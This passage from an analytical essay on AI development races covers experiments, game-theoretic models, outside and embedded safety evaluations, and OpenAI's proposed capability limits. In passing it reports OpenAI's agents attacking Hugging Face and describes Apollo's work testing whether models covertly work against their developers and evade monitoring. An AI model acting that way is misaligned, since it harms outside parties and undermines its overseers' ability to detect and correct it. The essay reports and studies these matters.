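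Opponents' behaviour better predicted the risks participants took. If a participant chose safe development in the last round and would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development in the next, the main analysis puts that chance at about 65 percent when the opponent has just chosen unsafe development. This increase fits the ratchet effect.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

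The experimenters had not planned any of these analyses, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. In the type of analysis they had planned, the effect of the opponent's last choice fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). All the measured factors together explain only a small part of why people chose as they did in a given round.

The experiment still shows that people take risks in a race without misjudging how dangerous their rival is. Participants had little to misjudge, because the screen showed them their opponent's accumulated risk. They also had little room to disagree about the danger, since the instructions stated the odds. The remaining explanations are competition, confusion, boredom and the appeal of a quick payoff.

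The experiment can't show how much bias would add to the risk taken, because it left out the danger that rivals pose to each other, which is where bias matters in an AI race. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Participants had no reason to fear an opponent's unsafe development, except that it might win the opponent the prize, so they could not reason that a disaster would harm them equally whoever caused it.

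### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI language models with the human players in the same race. Both of the original experimenters also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

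People and models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. When the researchers sorted these sequences into eleven common patterns, they found people in all eleven but most models in only a few. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development almost as often as people did, yet about half of its races fitted none of the patterns. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's.

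Instructions about risk affected the models' play far more than people's own taste for risk affected theirs. Telling a model that the executive it was playing liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, choice of gamble had practically no correlation with unsafe play. But the comparison is uneven, because the models were following a description while the people were revealing their own preferences.

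The models' choices may not reflect much understanding of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. So the study is useful mainly as a warning against substituting language models for people in research on AI races, and it provides little evidence about what the companies that built the models would do.

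Neither study seems to have measured how dangerous players believed their rivals were. After the race, the human participants answered an open question about whether they had expected their opponent to choose safe or unsafe development more often, but a player can expect unsafe choices without misjudging the danger. In the study of language models, some instructions described the executive as believing either that rival firms do best through mutual restraint or that they do well only at one another's expense. Because the researchers assigned those beliefs to the models, the study can't show whether players form them on their own.

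### A study that would separate the explanations

In a better experiment, a catastrophe caused by either player's system would wipe out both players' earnings. Participants would not be told the exact risks. They would read a file about how two companies test their AI, as ambiguous as the motorcycle case that Babcock and colleagues used, and estimate the danger from each company. The experimenters would know the true figures and pay participants for accurate estimates.

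Some participants would then decide how much risk to take with no rival, and others would decide in a race. Half of each group would see the true risks first, and the other half would have only their own estimates. The table shows possible results, using invented figures for the average risk that participants accept.

| | Participants see the true risks | Participants have only their own estimates |
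|---|---|---|
| No rival | 8% | 10% |
| A rival | 20% | 29% |

Participants who know the true risks and have no rival accept a risk of 8 percent because they think the prize is worth it. Competition adds 12 points, even when everyone knows the true risks. Participants who have no rival but must estimate the risks themselves accept 2 points more than those who know them, because on average they think the technology is safer than it is. Together these come to 22 percent. The remaining 7 points appear only when participants both have a rival and must estimate the risks themselves.

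Those 7 points could still come from honest mistakes. To test whether self-serving bias causes them, the experimenters could tell some participants which company they are playing before they read the file and others afterward, as Babcock and colleagues did with the two sides in court. If the extra risk is much larger among those told beforehand, then knowing which company they are playing distorts their estimates. The experimenters could also let each pair vote on a binding limit for both players. Participants who vote for the limit but take large risks without it are behaving as Barnett said trapped companies would.

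The study would have to be large. The existing experiment had about 100 people in each group and could detect only fairly large differences. Detecting an effect half as large as the one it found between its lowest and highest risk levels would take more than 500 people in each group, and the number would be higher still because players in the same race influence each other.

Even a clear result would come from people playing for a few pounds, so it would be worth asking staff at AI companies similar questions, privately and anonymously. They could say how long they would test their next model if no other company could build one, how long they would test it if they had proof that their rivals were as careful as they are, and how long they actually expect to test it. If proof about rivals would add months of testing, misjudgement could be a large part of the problem. If testing would be months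 longer only without rivals, competition probably matters more. Staff who gave the same answer to all three questions would be the people Barnett had in mind.

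## What could correct a developer's view of its rivals

A developer that thinks too badly of its rivals may be judging good evidence unfairly, or it may have too little evidence to judge. These problems need different remedies. A developer that judges its rivals accurately may still have a reason to cut corners, and only a change in what it stands to gain can remove that reason.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

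Babcock and colleagues managed to reduce the bias in an experiment with the same motorcycle case that had revealed it in students. They formed 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. In 23 pairs, both students read a short note after studying the file. It warned them that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and it asked them to write down the weaknesses in theirs. The other 26 pairs did not get the note.

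Only one of the 23 pairs that did the exercise failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 that didn't. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was $4,676 instead of $21,783. A gap of $4,676 could easily have arisen by chance, so the exercise may have removed the bias completely. But with so few pairs, a true gap of $15,000 would also fit the data.

In earlier experiments by the same researchers, merely telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. Warnings usually seem to fail against other biases too, but asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong often helps. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions.

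Not every attempt has succeeded. Spamann reports that his law students' bias persisted despite an intervention. The exercise is promising but unreliable, and nobody has tried it on AI developers.

An AI company could easily copy the students' exercise. Before deciding that a rival's carelessness justified an earlier release, its leaders could write down how their own safeguards might fail and where the rival's might be better. In the two-developer race described earlier, underrating one's own risk did twice as much harm as overrating the rival's by the same amount, so an honest list of one's own weaknesses would address the worse mistake. The students' lists were private, but a company might have to hand its list over in a lawsuit, which would tempt its staff to write very little.

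If the exercise worked as well on companies as on these students, it would remove almost four-fifths of the bias. In the two-developer race, a shared bias of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 2, and the risk each developer ran would fall from 30 to about 22 percent. The risk could not fall below 20 percent, because even unbiased developers run that much risk to compete. A company also could not learn what a competitor does in private by reflecting on its own weaknesses, however honestly.

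### Learning how capable a rival is

More information about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show in a model of two states. As in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, but here the better performer doesn't always win. A state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

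where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

When states discover that one of them is far ahead, they compete less, since the leader can be careful and still win and the other has little hope of catching up. They cut their precautions drastically if they discover they are close, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide who wins.

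For example, suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, *m* is 8, and a rival's safe success is worth half as much to a state as its own. If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each runs a 25 percent risk of disaster. If they learn that they are equally capable, each runs a 50 percent risk. If they learn that one has a capability of 0.5 and the other has 0, the stronger state runs a 4 percent risk. The weaker state runs a 37 percent risk but usually loses, so the total chance of disaster is about 11 percent.

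Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the danger is lower when every state's capability is public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. The leading American AI companies are so close in capability that publishing exactly where each one stands could encourage them to race harder.

Information can also arrive too late, as news about the German bomb project did. The paper quotes Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

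### Learning how careful a rival is

Neither state in this model ever misjudges the other's safety, but the payoffs do imply how a state would respond to a different level of it. When capabilities are public, a state's best choice is

*s*ᵢ = (1 − *η*)*s*ⱼ + 1/(*mp*ⱼ)

up to the maximum of 1. Here *s*ⱼ is the rival's safety, *p*ⱼ is the rival's chance of winning, and *η* is enmity.

A safer rival gives a state two reasons to be more careful. Losing is less frightening, because the rival's system will probably work. The rival is also slower, so the state can take more care without falling behind. Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety of 0.5, as in the example, and one learns that its rival has in fact committed to 0.7. The best choice for the state that learns this rises to about 0.65. If it instead learns that the rival is at only 0.3, its best choice falls to about 0.36.

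Evidence about rivals' safeguards reduces the pressure to race only if it shows that rivals are safer than expected. If developers have a self-serving bias, the evidence should show this more often than not. It would be bad news for a developer that had trusted a careless rival, though that developer might still prefer to know.

Information about a model's safety is hard to separate in practice from information about its capabilities. A company that wants to prove that its monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in its newest model has to let someone examine the model, and rivals may learn how capable it is from a published account of the tests. An outside evaluator can reduce this risk by seeing everything and publishing only what concerns safety.

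### What outside evaluations let a rival learn

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which is still the most direct examination one leading developer has made of another's work. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved. The testers learned how a rival's public models responded to misuse and to simulated temptations, but nothing about its unreleased models, its protection against theft, or what its leaders would do if a test went badly.

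METR went further in early 2026, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. METR also reviewed non-public evidence about how each company controlled its AI agents. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that every company received its own private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report. A rival could therefore learn METR's conclusions about the dangers inside these companies without seeing most of the evidence.

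After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some evaluators thought this kind of access was inadequate. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

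Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it with "employee-like access". Apollo welcomed the promises, but *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that such evaluators might achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

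OpenAI announced its first arrangement on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success | A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still needs agreement |
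| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see far more than Anthropic's testers could in 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training. But Anthropic will see only what the assessors publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself to protect security or intellectual property.

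The arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

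In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A competitor wondering whether OpenAI would delay a profitable release after a bad test result would learn little from them. He also worries that employees will be afraid to speak, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators.

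Apollo can at least tell readers what it could not check, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A rival with a low opinion of OpenAI might read a refusal as proof of guilt, even if OpenAI had a good reason to refuse.

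OpenAI learns nothing about Anthropic from any of this, and two days after the announcement Altman still could not judge Anthropic's safety. TheWrap reports that he also called for more transparency among competitors. Anthropic's evaluators would have to publish comparable findings before he could judge it. Such findings would also help to enforce OpenAI's rule that, before weakening its safeguards in response to a rival, it must confirm that the rival's are weaker.

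Outside evaluation can also reveal what a company would rather keep from competitors. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that its capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this progress. That analysis might have helped a rival catch up. The published finding is valuable to the public, but it is information about capability, which could make a close rival cut corners in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

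### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Two developers that know everything about each other may still race. The unbiased developers in the earlier example each ran a 20 percent risk, although both would have been better off with a common limit of 10 percent. A binding limit changes the incentive to race, because a developer that takes more care no longer has to lose ground to its rival.

OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November 2026. It wants an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass people, and a requirement that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor their models' behaviour. The company complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave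 the example of its pause in September, which it said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Its logarithm is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical *q* of about 40 percent, and 0.76 to about 47 percent.

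Those two figures come from a 22 November post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the company's main set of test texts. A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

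He lists several weaknesses in the measure. Developers train and test their models on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its own internal code. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without its perplexity changing. A company could therefore stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system, and a suspicious rival would have good reason to think it might.

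Pachocki also admits that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks the need for common standards is more urgent. Rivals learn mostly about capability from the figures. A rival that finds it is only slightly behind could speed up, especially before any limit is in force. Neither Pachocki's post nor The Vanguard USA's description of the news coverage mentions another developer agreeing to the plan.

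Common rules, like a slower pace, can be criticized for protecting the leading companies, particularly if those companies write the standard and choose tests that suit their own methods. OpenAI says the standards should accommodate different technical approaches, but it doesn't say who would judge whether they do.

A ceiling on capability, unlike a rule that slowed everyone equally, would stop the leader first and let others catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, so the company could lose a great deal if it is ahead. But the first developer to prove its safeguards would get to continue while the others wait. Without comparable figures from OpenAI's competitors, an outsider cannot tell whether the company would gain or lose overall.

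### When both sides would rather pause

An agreement has to hold even though each side fears that the other will cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe with its own system, and a state that pauses runs none. The researchers chose the 15 percent figure partly on the basis of surveys of AI experts.

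A simplified version with partly invented numbers shows how the fear works. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −3 to each state. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The states are equally capable, but one that races against a pausing rival wins 80 percent of the time. The table gives the expected value of each choice for a state.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
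|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| The state races | 0.32 | −0.03 |

Both states prefer pausing together to any other outcome. A state that is sure its rival will pause has no reason to cheat, because racing would lower its expected value from 0.50 to 0.32. But if it expects its rival to race, it does better to race as well. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". With these numbers, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 43 percent chance that its rival will.

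A self-serving bias could determine whether two states race. Suppose each would pause if it trusted the other, but each thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that its rival will keep its word. Both then race, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right. Correcting both estimates would be enough to stop the race, even if neither state changed what it wants.

In what the researchers call "Preemption", better estimates would not help. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 1 instead of 3, a state's expected payoff would be 0.56 from racing against a rival that paused and 0.50 from pausing too, so it would race even if it trusted the rival completely. An agreement would then need a penalty for cheating larger than the difference between those payoffs. If the loss were more than 7.5, however, each state would pause whatever the other did.

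The researchers also describe races between unequal states, in which the leader may fear a catastrophe enough to pause while the weaker state, which has little chance of winning otherwise, races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help, because neither side can count on winning by rushing. Publishing evidence of capability could reduce that uncertainty, which is another reason to be careful about it.

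Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see the danger. They cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But governments would have to decide whether to pause, and public worry is weak evidence of how much a government thinks it would lose. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence.

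The model also allows only two choices, whereas a real developer could secretly keep training on a small scale during a pause. Evaluators inside each company could make this harder to hide if they could see all its large training runs. OpenAI's current assessors have a narrower task, since METR's first study covers a single run that METR and OpenAI agreed on. A rival that feared secret training elsewhere in OpenAI would still have to trust the company's own account.
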